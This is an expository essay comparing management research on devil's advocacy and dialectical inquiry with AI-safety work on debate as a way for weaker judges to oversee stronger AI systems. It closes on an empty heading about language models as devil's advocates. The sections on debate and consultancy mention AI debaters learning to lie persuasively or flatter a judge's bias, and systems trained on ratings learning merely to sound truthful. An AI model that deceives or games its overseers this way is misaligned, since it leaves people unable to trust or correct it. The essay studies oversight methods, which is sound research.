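# When adversarial debate improves human judgement and when it fails

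## Two kinds of organised disagreement and how their success is measured

In adversarial argument, someone is assigned to argue against a plan or an answer before anyone accepts it, as happens in court. Management scholars have studied it since the late 1960s as a remedy for planners and committees who agree too easily. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied it as a way for people to check the answers of AI systems that know more than they do. Both groups expect a person who hears the case against a proposal to decide better than one who hears only the case for it. But they have tested this with different tasks and different measures of success, so a finding from one field does not automatically apply to the other.

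### Disagreement inside a group

The management work began with *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, in which Mason (1969) argued that a good planning method should expose the assumptions under a plan so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. He thought that existing methods often did neither, and he tried his own on strategic planning at a company called RMK Abrasives.

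The psychologist Irving Janis came to a similar remedy by studying political disasters. In *Groupthink*, he asked how President Kennedy's able advisers could have approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and concluded that in a close-knit group the wish to agree can override realistic appraisal of the alternatives. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of those advisers, set out strong objections in a memorandum to the President but kept quiet in the meetings. Kennedy asked sceptical questions himself, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt on the spot and did not ask whether anyone else shared it. One of the nine precautions Janis recommended was that at least one member should play devil's advocate whenever a group weighs its options, challenging the majority's case as "a good lawyer" would. His argument shows why people thought devil's advocacy worth trying, but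 it is weak evidence that the method works because it rested on a few historical episodes, a sample that the management scholars Aldag and Fuller later criticised as small and restricted.

Suppose a manufacturer's management committee is considering building a second plant. Under *devil's advocacy*, a person assigned to attack the proposal might point out that the sales forecast is two years old and the budget leaves out freight, but offers no alternative plan. Under *dialectical inquiry*, someone first identifies the proposal's assumptions, for instance that demand will grow and that customers care about fast delivery. A second team then builds a counter-plan on the opposite assumptions, perhaps to contract the extra production out to another firm, and the committee hears the two plans argued against each other.

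Cosier, a management researcher who compared the two procedures, thought the fundamental difference was the counter-plan, which dialectical inquiry requires and devil's advocacy does not. This difference makes the experiments harder to interpret, because a committee that does better after dialectical inquiry may have benefited from the criticism or from the second plan, which gave it an option nobody had considered. Researchers usually compare both procedures with what *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the expert approach, in which staff experts prepare an analysis and a proposal, and the managers use these to make their decision.

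### Debate before a weaker judge

The AI work starts from a problem in training. Developers improve AI systems partly by having people rate their outputs, but the raters' judgement limits the quality of those ratings. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise more capable AI systems. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as giving accurate training signals even to systems that have surpassed human experts.

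Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method in which two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning at the other's expense. The verdicts serve as the reward in training, so that after training the developers can take a system's answer without staging the debate. Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that honesty should be the winning strategy, but this argument does not establish whether real judges can follow the exchange.

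Most experiments since then have used a simpler version. From here on, *debate* means two debaters arguing for opposing answers before a judge, with the experimenter usually deciding who argues for which answer. In a debate about the same river site, an outside judge, such as an accountant, would replace the committee. Instead of making a decision about the site, she would answer a question of fact, such as whether the ground can carry the planned machinery according to the geological survey. Both debaters have read the two-hundred-page survey, but the accountant hasn't and might not understand it if she did. One debater argues yes and the other no, and after a few rounds she chooses an answer.

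Researchers compare a debate judge's performance with that of two other judges. An *unaided judge* answers the question without hearing any adviser or debater. In *consultancy*, the judge can question a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised this procedure as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

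### Who argues and who decides

On the manufacturer's committee, the people who argue also decide. The member who opposed the plant and the member who proposed it both have votes, and all the members will have to live with the result and keep working together. They are also roughly equals, in that any of them could in principle have thought of the freight costs.

The accountant has no proposal to defend, and she knows less than either of the people trying to persuade her. Her position is harder because she cannot check most of what she hears, but she can change her mind without losing face. The debaters have no reason to change theirs. In the game described by Irving and colleagues, a debater who switches to a new line of argument has admitted defeat and loses. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural, since both sides in a human discussion learn as they go.

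The two procedures therefore address different failures. A devil's advocate is meant to help when people keep their objections to themselves or have too little motive to look for problems. Schlesinger, for example, already had objections to the Bay of Pigs plan, but the group lacked a setting in which he would press them. Debate is meant to help a judge who has no objection to suppress, because she would not have found the flaw however free she felt to speak. One procedure could work even if the other fails.

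The contrast has exceptions. *Dialectical Approach*, a short guide to the management techniques, describes a version of devil's advocacy in which the planner and the appointed adversary confront each other while the key decision makers look on, which is nearly a debate before a judge. In some management experiments, each subject works alone rather than in a group, reading or watching the opposing material and then writing a recommendation. In some studies on the AI side, the arguers do decide. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, mention an experiment by Chen and colleagues on collecting better data from human annotators, in which pairs of people who had given different answers discussed them and could then revise them. How a study arranged these roles matters more than which literature it comes from.

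### Rated quality and known answers

Nobody knows the correct answer to whether the manufacturer should build the plant. Even if it loses money for ten years, its defenders can say that the alternative would have lost more. Researchers who study planning therefore tend to rely on ratings. Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from the United Way of America, a charity, to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. Every planner wrote a report on the same case, and assessors judged the reports on criteria including whether they took an appropriate degree of risk.

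A rating of this kind measures how good a plan looks to a competent assessor, and for many decisions no better measure exists. But assessors may share the assumption that a devil's advocate should have attacked, and then they won't mark a plan down for leaving it unchallenged. They may also reward a report for sounding thorough.

The survey question has a correct answer, so an experimenter who has read the survey can count how often judges get such questions right. Michael and colleagues did this with reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debate is meant to settle questions for which no other source of truth exists, but Irving and Askell point out that without such a source nobody can tell whether debate has settled them correctly. They therefore begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge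 does not. However, a two-option question about a text is very different from a decision about a plant, and improvement on one measure does not necessarily mean improvement on the other. For example, a committee could write a better-rated plan without any member becoming more accurate about the facts.

Known answers also let researchers measure *calibration*, or how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often she is right. If the accountant is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence are correct. To encourage honest reports of confidence, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she put on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she chose to prolong the session. Before that deduction, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, one who put 50% on it scores −1, and one who put 90% on the wrong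 answer scores about −3.3. Under such a rule, a judge gets her best average score by reporting what she actually believes. Good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. On questions with two equally likely answers, a judge who always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Why a trusting judge scores 50% in consultancy

In the standard form of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant an answer to argue for. Michael and colleagues assigned the right or wrong answer at random, each half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got the same balance by running every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and averaging the judge's accuracy over the two runs.

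Now let the accountant believe everything that her adviser tells her, over 100 questions. In 50 of them the adviser is arguing for the truth, and she is right. In the other 50 the adviser is arguing for the falsehood, and she is wrong. Her accuracy is 50%, exactly what she would get by tossing a coin, and it stays there however knowledgeable the adviser is. More generally, let *t* be the share of truthful consultants she believes and *f* the share of untruthful ones. Then

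accuracy = ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*).

Her accuracy depends only on the gap between *t* and *f*. If she believes 90% of the truthful consultants and 60% of the others, she is right 65% of the time. If she believes none of them, *t* and *f* are both zero and she is right 50% of the time.

Michael and colleagues chose this harsh arrangement because it gives the two answers equal odds, as debate does, and because it represents the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the system learns merely to sound truthful. But it also makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, because somebody always argues for the correct answer in a debate, while nobody does in half of all consultancies. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) objects that finding debate better than this baseline just means that hearing both sides is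 better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that the baseline is probably weak.

They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend. If the adviser picks correctly 90% of the time, the accountant who believes everything is also right 90% of the time. Real advisers fall somewhere between these arrangements, and a user seldom knows where. So a comparison with consultancy means little unless one knows who chose the consultant's side. The comparison with the unaided judge is often more informative, because it shows whether the judge gained anything by listening. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* proposes measuring, instead of judge accuracy, how much more reward an adviser or debater earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the reward is being believed, then in a consultancy this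 is the gap *t* − *f* again.

### Judges who cannot find the objection themselves

The central question is whether a judge who cannot produce the counterarguments becomes more accurate when an opponent supplies them. Suppose the debater arguing "no" tells the accountant that page 140 of the survey reports soft clay four metres down. The other debater replies that the planned piles go down twelve metres, to rock. The accountant would not have come up with either point herself, and before the reply she may have felt sure that the clay settled the matter. In the debate, she only has to judge whether the second point answers the first.

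Irving and Askell thought that people might be able to do this, since a good enough judge could follow arguments that she could not have come up with. They also warned that a judge with a strong bias may welcome arguments that flatter it, and that a debater trained to win will learn to supply them. They guessed that debate improves the verdicts of judges above a certain threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it, but they did not claim to know on which side of the threshold people fall. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the still-open question of whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one copy points out flaws in the other's argument.

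Because AI systems in 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, called on social scientists to run the experiment with people in all three roles. They asked for tasks in which the false answer is plausible and the debaters know more than the judge. The judge must also be able to check something, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The debaters need to be good at both lying and telling the truth. Otherwise honesty may win only because the liars were clumsy, and the result would be weak evidence about a trained AI system.

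Their own informal trials revealed a problem that none of these conditions covers. In a debate on a point of theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and therefore sided with the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, so the mistake was never corrected. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

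## What devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry do to group decisions

Members of a management committee are less likely to be stuck with a misunderstanding of that kind, because they can interrupt and correct one another. But they can't correct an assumption that they all share and nobody mentions. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both make somebody responsible for raising such assumptions. In most of the experiments in which groups argued face to face, assessors rated the plans of groups using either method higher than those of groups that talked until they agreed. Members of the arguing groups were also less willing to accept their own group's decisions. Which method works better is much less clear, and management researchers disputed it for most of the 1980s.

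### One plan under both procedures

Suppose the manufacturer's operations director proposes the second plant. Nobody disputes her main fact, that the present factory ran at 95% of capacity last year. Her plan also assumes, among other things, that orders will keep growing and that no outside firm could match the company's quality.

Under devil's advocacy, the director presents the plan and the chair appoints a critic. The critic checks the plan for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies, the faults listed in *Dialectical Approach*. He might find that a third of last year's extra orders came from one customer who was restocking after a warehouse fire. He presents his critique in writing or at a meeting. The decision makers then accept the plan, modify it or have it redeveloped, and the director might propose a smaller plant. Everyone knows the critic is playing a part, which the psychologist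 Charlan Nemeth regards as the weakness of the method.

In dialectical inquiry, the opposing team takes a written list of the director's assumptions and supposes that each one is false. If last year's orders were a temporary peak and an outside firm could do the work well enough, the company should contract out the extra production instead of building. The team has to turn this into a complete counter-plan with its own costs. Both teams present their plans and argue over the assumptions, and then the committee decides which assumptions it believes and bases a final plan on them. The final plan can differ from both teams' plans. For example, the company could contract out the work for a year, take an option on the land, and build only if orders from other customers keep rising.

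A devil's advocate can succeed by finding any serious fault in the plan, but the opposing team in dialectical inquiry has the harder job of showing that a different reading of the same facts leads to a workable plan. *Dialectical Approach* considers dialectical inquiry more balanced for this reason, and warns that a devil's advocate tends to dwell on the negative. Simko (1992) also favours dialectical inquiry in the doctoral dissertation *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, but complains that building the counter-plan by reversing the first plan can leave many alternatives unexamined. In the plant example, neither team has any reason to propose a night shift at the existing factory.

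### Mason's method in a company

Mason took the structure of dialectical inquiry from the philosopher C. West Churchman's reading of Hegel, in which a thesis conflicts with its opposite, the antithesis, to produce a synthesis. In Mason's field study, as Simko recounts it, two groups of top executives held almost completely opposed views of how their company worked, and they had to decide before anyone could test the assumptions behind either view.

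Mason presented both sides himself. He showed that every one of the company's ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives disagreed about what to assume when reading the figures, though they had thought they disagreed about the figures themselves. Mason kept new evidence out of the confrontation so that the executives could examine each position on its merits. Afterwards he asked them to write a new plan.

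Others developed this into a longer procedure. *Assumptional Analysis* (1979) set out a systematic way to uncover planning assumptions, analyse their effect and challenge them. In a closely related version that Simko describes, managers list the assumptions under their existing strategies, negate them, and check whether the company's data could support a strategy built on the negations. They then pool all the strategies and rate each assumption by its importance and by how certain they are of it. The manufacturer's committee could use such a rating to decide where to spend its remaining time. If the whole case for the plant depends on continued growth in orders and nobody is sure of that growth, someone should call the customers to check.

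Executives in these field studies generally thought they understood their problem better afterwards, but this is weak evidence that they made better decisions. The researchers did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other method, so they could not tell what the same executives would have done after an equally long meeting of another kind. Mason and his collaborator Ian Mitroff also acknowledged that companies often called them in after becoming disillusioned with their usual planning methods. Managers in that position may welcome almost any change.

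### Experiments in which people read the opposing advice

Richard Cosier and his colleagues wanted controlled comparisons, and several of their experiments used *cue-learning tasks*. In such a task, a participant sees several numbers, called cues, and uses them to predict another number that depends on them imperfectly. Cosier and Schwenk (1980), for instance, asked 96 undergraduate business students to predict companies' price/earnings ratios from three accounting ratios that measured liquidity, inventory turnover and debt. A typical task of this type follows the formula

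outcome = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + error,

where the *x*'s are the cues and the *b*'s are weights that the experimenter has chosen and the participant does not know. The experimenter also decides how much of the variation in the outcome the cues explain, a share written *R*². If *R*² is 0.64, the predictions of someone who has worked out the weights exactly will still correlate with the outcomes at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

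Each student received an expert's written plan, either alone, with a critique (devil's advocacy), or with a counter-plan (dialectical inquiry). Cosier and Schwenk suggested that people given a counter-plan are tempted to pick one of the two plans, whereas people given a critique go back to the data. This difference matters when both plans are wrong. If the expert's plan is based on debt and the counter-plan on liquidity, a student who chooses between them will never find out that inventory turnover carries the most weight.

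Because these tasks have known outcomes, they come closer than most management research to testing whether opposing arguments make a judge more accurate. In 1978, Cosier, Ruble and Aplin gave 84 MBA students three sets of prediction trials. The students saw opposing predictions in some trials and predictions that more or less agreed in others. According to Simko, they found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. The experiment is a poor test of argument, because the students saw conflicting predictions without any argument over why one should be better than the other. It is still a good reason to distrust people's own reports that disagreement helped them.

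In a second experiment from the same paper, 108 undergraduates each managed a simulated small shop that sold two products. They made eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion, and the researchers scored them by profit. Without telling the students, the researchers had placed them in three different markets. After the second round, some students received a plan and a counter-plan, some a plan and a critique, and some a single expert plan, while a control group received no planning advice. Students with the critique made more money than those with the counter-plan or the expert plan in all three markets, but they beat the control group in only two.

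Comparison with the control group serves the same purpose here as comparison with an unaided judge in AI debate. A critique can improve on unchallenged expert advice and still leave people no better off than if they had received no advice, which is roughly what happened in one of the three markets.

Dialectical inquiry also did badly in Cosier and Aplin's experiment with the United Way planners, who worked alone and by post. Assessors gave the most consistently low ratings to planners who had read a plan and a counter-plan, and thought their reports avoided risk too much. Simko finds this unsurprising because none of the planners had anyone to argue with.

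Schwenk's 1982 experiment, again with undergraduates, was potentially more revealing because it added a condition in which participants received both a critique and a counter-plan. They did better than people given only a plan and a counter-plan, and so did people given a critique alone. This suggests that the critique was responsible for the improvement. The management researchers Chanin and Shapiro objected that dialectical inquiry had always included critical attack, and that Cosier and Schwenk had left it out of their version. On that reading, Schwenk had shown only that dialectical inquiry works better when it includes the critique. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the counter-plan helps, because devil's advocacy also did well without one.

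### Experiments in which groups argue

From the mid-1980s, David Schweiger and his colleagues had people do the arguing themselves. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or *consensus*, in which members discuss the problem and agree on a recommendation without assigning anyone to oppose it. Assessors with a background in management teaching or research rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that both forms of organised conflict led to better-rated recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. The researchers also claimed that dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to the surface. But dialectical inquiry directs a group's effort at that task, so this advantage is little evidence that it led to better final decisions.

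Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used the same design to examine whether groups made good use of their members. Suppose four people would separately write plans rated 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. A group plan rated 5.5 is better than their average but worse than the best member's plan. Groups using either conflict method produced work rated above their members' average and, in Simko's account, above the best member's as well. Consensus groups did not differ significantly from either standard. Organised conflict therefore apparently did more than help groups recognise which member was right.

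Results from MBA students may not hold for people whose jobs involve planning. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, therefore studied fast-advancing middle managers over repeated sessions. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy again made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more. This time the two conflict methods did not differ. Practice also improved decisions under all three approaches, which suggests that single-session experiments may underestimate how well groups can decide once they are used to a method.

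Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and an expert-based approach in groups that met face to face or communicated by computer. Groups given devil's advocacy developed and considered more solutions to a case problem, and selected a better recommendation, than groups in either of the other conditions. The counter-plan used in dialectical inquiry may have narrowed the discussion to two options, much as Cosier and Schwenk had suspected from the cue-learning work, even though one would expect a second option to widen the search.

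Organised conflict does not always produce better decisions than consensus. Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) studied groups working online from different places and reported no difference in decision effectiveness between dialectical inquiry and a constructive form of consensus. Members using dialectical inquiry still thought their groups had evaluated the problem more deeply. Like the MBA students who liked conflicting predictions, they had a better impression of the process than the measured results supported.

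In nearly all these groups, members worked from the same written case, so the gains presumably came from examining shared information more closely. These tasks were not hidden profiles, in which members must pool facts that each of them holds alone.

### What the groups paid for it

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working with their groups and more ready to accept their groups' decisions than members of devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry groups. Schweiger and colleagues also found lower acceptance in the conflict groups when the members were middle managers. This could matter a great deal in a company, because people who lose an argument may still have to carry out the decision. For example, the manufacturer's sales director would have to sell the second plant's products even if he had argued against building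 it.

But lower acceptance may not be a fault. A person who has just heard the best case against a plan probably ought to be less enthusiastic about it, and some of the contentment in consensus groups may come from never having heard that case. Researchers would have to see what happens when the decisions are put into practice to know whether the loss outweighs the gain, and Simko complains that research on dialectical inquiry stops at the recommendation. He also points out that a student who says she would rather not continue with her group may be reacting more to her classmates, or even to the course, than to the procedure.

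The drawbacks also depend on how a group meets. In Valacich and Schwenk's experiment, groups that communicated by computer were more satisfied with the process than groups in the same room and equally satisfied with the outcome, but they needed more rounds of voting to reach agreement. Dialectical inquiry takes the most work because somebody has to write a second plan. But Schweiger and colleagues found that groups reached decisions faster as they gained experience, and that their members' reactions improved.

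Simko's own experiments suggest that a group might keep the benefit of dialectical inquiry with less conflict. Undergraduates, MBA students and working managers ran simulated firms in a computerised business game that tracked measures such as return on investment. Teams using dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus teams, and so did teams using a variant that Simko had devised to control confrontation. The variant teams performed about as well as the dialectical inquiry teams and reported significantly less conflict. If this result holds up, the method can work without the extra conflict. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than the variant's inventor had produced it.

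### Why the reviewers disagreed

By 1981 Cosier had found the field evidence for dialectical inquiry inconclusive, and thought a devil's advocate might give managers the same benefit without a counter-plan. Mitroff and Mason replied that policy and planning were largely metaphysical matters that traditional experiments could not test, and that the experimenters had not set up the dialectical method properly. In *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*, Cosier (1981) insisted that planning research needed controlled experiments, and criticised the failure to accept unfavourable evidence.

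The two camps wanted different things from the method. Mitroff saw dialectical inquiry mainly as a way for people with a stake in a problem to learn about it and invent new options. He thought experiments might be the best way to choose among options once a reasonably complete set was available. Cosier gave his participants a task and a score to maximise. A method could plausibly be good for learning and inventing options but mediocre for maximising a score, in which case the experiments and the field reports would both be right.

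Mitroff and Mason's narrower complaint, that two typed proposals are not a confrontation, is fair. Their broader claim, that experiments cannot test planning, is less convincing. If that were true, it is hard to see how a few uncontrolled cases could show that dialectical inquiry improves planning. Schweiger's group experiments also later showed that researchers can include real argument in a controlled comparison.

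Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that much of the dispute relied on cue-learning tasks with equivocal results, and reported signs that the order of presentation could affect the outcome. An order effect can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods. For example, if people lean towards whatever they read last, they will favour a counter-plan that always comes second, whether or not it is better. In a 1980 experiment, Cosier had varied the difficulty of the goal and the setting of the decision. He found no overall difference between the two methods, but the order in which people worked through the settings mattered, and the setting seemed to be important for those using dialectical inquiry.

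With results this mixed, a reviewer's conclusion depends heavily on how they are combined. A reviewer who counts statistically significant findings will treat a small experiment that narrowly missed significance as a failure. A meta-analyst converts each result into a common unit, usually the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and averages across experiments. If plans written after a critique average 6 on a rating scale, plans written without one average 5.5, and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

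Schwenk's (1989) *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same disputed studies. In Simko's summary, Schwenk found neither method superior, which persuaded Simko to drop devil's advocacy from his own experiments. But an average difference near zero could mean either that the methods are equally good everywhere or that each is better in some circumstances and the differences cancel out.

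### Better than what, and by whose rating?

Some of the gains look more impressive than they are because of the comparison used. In the experiments with written advice, people in the expert condition read one document, while those in the conflict conditions read two and may have done better because they had more material to think about. A fairer test would give the expert group a second document of equal length that supports the plan, but none of the experiments described above included such a group. Consensus groups are a more demanding comparison because their members can raise objections whenever they like. Comparing against them still doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from opposition and how much from having any structure at all. Fjermestad (2019) notes in an extensive review, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, that groups seeking consensus without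 a specific procedure often do worse than groups that follow one.

Most of the group experiments also relied on assessors' ratings. The experiments scored by outcomes had more mixed results. Conflicting predictions did not improve the MBA students' accuracy, a critique raised profits compared with no advice in two of three markets, and dialectical inquiry beat consensus in Simko's business game. However, the realism of a simulated firm is limited by the rules its designer wrote.

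Later reviews have been fairly favourable to devil's advocacy. In a systematic review of techniques for intelligence analysts, Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence that it works and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His own experiment, with 21 graduate students, confirmed two other findings of the review but not its finding on devil's advocacy. Fjermestad counted 52 studies of organised conflict since Mason's. He concluded that the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry while the experiments favour devil's advocacy, and that it matters whether people take part in the argument or only receive it. The field and laboratory results conflict less than they seem to, because the early field studies never tried both methods on the same problem.

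Fjermestad also noticed that the field studies included managers with authority over the group, while the experiments did not. A student assigned to criticize a case-study plan risks nothing by doing it well. A critic on the manufacturer's committee may be opposing a plant that the chief executive already wants, and Simko expects people to argue less enthusiastically against a plan once it seems acceptable to top management.

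## Whether the critic has to mean it

Even a critic with nothing to fear from the chief executive may have little effect if everyone knows the chair told him to object. Charlan Nemeth has long argued that an assigned critic changes people's thinking less than a sincere dissenter does, and can even leave them more attached to their first view. Her experiments support this claim about people's thinking, but she did not test whether sincere dissent makes their decisions more correct. Assigned critics have also done better in other experiments than in hers.

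### Why listeners might discount a role

Suppose the manufacturer's production manager points out that one customer's restocking after the warehouse fire inflated last year's orders. If she raises this unprompted, her colleagues may wonder why she is risking a quarrel with the operations director, and whether she might be right. But if the chair appointed her to criticise the plan, they already know why she is speaking. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. If the critic has no real opinion for her listeners to change, they may go over the reasons for their own view instead.

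Some of this discounting is sensible. Suppose a sincere critic objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. If a listener starts at even odds, her objection should make him think the plan is 80% likely to be bad. An appointed critic objects to every plan, so the fact that he objects should leave the listener at 50%. This is one reason to let a critic agree when there is nothing to criticise, as some AI researchers do. But the warehouse fire matters equally whoever mentions it, so a committee that ignores it because of the critic's role is making a mistake.

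The Catholic Church has used both assigned and sincere critics. Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he still improved its scrutiny of the evidence, but one case isn't enough to show that he did.

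### Nemeth's scripted critics

To test whether the role itself matters, Nemeth had to keep the arguments the same. In her first experiment, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They discussed a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Pretesting had shown that people favoured low awards, and every participant started below $150,000. The messages they read, supposedly from one another, came from a script.

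Each participant learned on the first ballot that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition, the third agreed as well. In the other two, the third person argued for a high award, using the same arguments in both. Participants in one of these conditions took this to be the person's true opinion, while those in the other knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate and did not know what the advocate really thought.

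Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separated original ones from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted which side each favoured. People who had faced sincere dissent listed the greatest number of original thoughts and considered both sides fairly evenly. People who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position than those who had faced sincere dissent, which is roughly the opposite of the technique's purpose.

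Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then examined whether it would help if listeners knew the critic's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds on screen while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one condition she appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three, participants knew that she had agreed to play devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what they knew about her own view:

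- her view was unknown;
- she disagreed with what she was arguing;
- she agreed with what she was arguing.

Participants then wrote as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality. Sincere dissent produced more solutions and more creative ones than any version of devil's advocacy. The three versions did not differ significantly on any measure.

The critic who agreed with what she was arguing, and was known to agree, did no better than a critic who believed the opposite. So it seems that believing the argument is not enough, and that being asked to object makes a critic less effective. Perhaps people are impressed by someone who speaks up without being asked, or perhaps the label "devil's advocate" made them treat the discussion as an exercise. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the lack of a significant difference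 does not prove that the three versions of the role were equally effective. But if the result is right, a chair who appoints the committee's one real sceptic as devil's advocate may make her less effective.

None of these is a measure of accuracy. The injury case had no correct award, and listing three reasons on each side does not necessarily bring someone closer to a fair one than listing five on one side. A longer list of solutions helps only if the group then picks a good one. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, maintain that dissent stimulates wider thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. That benefits a group looking for ideas. But when the accountant must decide whether the ground will carry the machinery, a sincere but mistaken dissenter might only make her less sure of a correct answer.

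Fixing the script also removed some differences that matter outside the laboratory. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research in which appointed devil's advocates struggled to argue points they did not believe, and so raised superficial objections. If that is common, Nemeth's scripts understate the advantage of a sincere critic. But a scripted critic also cannot follow up a weak reply, as a good devil's advocate would.

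### Divided groups and appointed critics

Other researchers have studied sincere dissent by putting people who already disagree in the same group. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey divided 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option beforehand, and in the rest one member favoured a different option from the other two. Only some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy.

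The researchers examined what information the groups looked for. Groups tend to seek material that supports the option they already prefer. The manufacturer's committee would show this bias if it could order five reports favourable to the plant and five unfavourable ones, and ordered four favourable and one unfavourable. Real disagreement among the members did more to prevent the bias than devil's advocacy did. Confidence seemed to explain part of the effect, which makes sense because a group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to read the case against it.

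This result is more useful to a manager than Nemeth's because it concerns how working people search for information before deciding, though it doesn't cover the decision itself. A group can read a balanced set of reports and still choose badly, but a group that never orders the unfavourable reports is unlikely to discover a fault described only in them.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study a decision that groups faced repeatedly. Escalation of commitment means persisting with a losing course of action or investing more in it. The manufacturer would be escalating if it kept paying for a half-built plant mainly because it had already spent so much. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then put them in groups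 of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of the groups. Escalation fell over the series of decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

The two kinds of dissent may therefore work better together than either does alone, possibly because a minority member gets tired of losing the same argument and an appointed critic keeps the question open. Greitemeyer and colleagues discussed whether less escalation was rational, and did not present it as automatically better. Someone who keeps investing after a loss may be right to do so if the prospects are still good.

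These experiments and Schweiger's comparisons with consensus groups are evidence that an assigned critic can help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) also cite Schwenk's 1990 summary, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Some evidence also comes from a task with a correct answer, solving a murder mystery. Roberto (2012) reports that he, Waddell and Yoon asked one member of some groups to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning, and that these groups did much better than groups without a devil's advocate.

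The disagreement comes partly from what the assigned critic is compared with. An assigned critic can be worse than a sincere one and still better than none, and a manager often has no sincere critic available. But this doesn't explain why no version of devil's advocacy significantly improved the solutions in Nemeth's second experiment. The procedures probably matter too. Schweiger's groups had to rework their recommendation in response to criticism, whereas Nemeth's participants read objections and then wrote down their own ideas. People may find it harder to dismiss an objection they have to answer, even if they know that the critic is acting.

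Nemeth herself allows that effort can partly make up for the lack of a real dissenter. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, she recommends that people spend several days writing pages on why their decision is wrong, then defend what they have written under questioning. This is also an assigned task, but unlike in ordinary devil's advocacy, the person who favours the decision has to build the case against it.

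### Language models as devil's advocates

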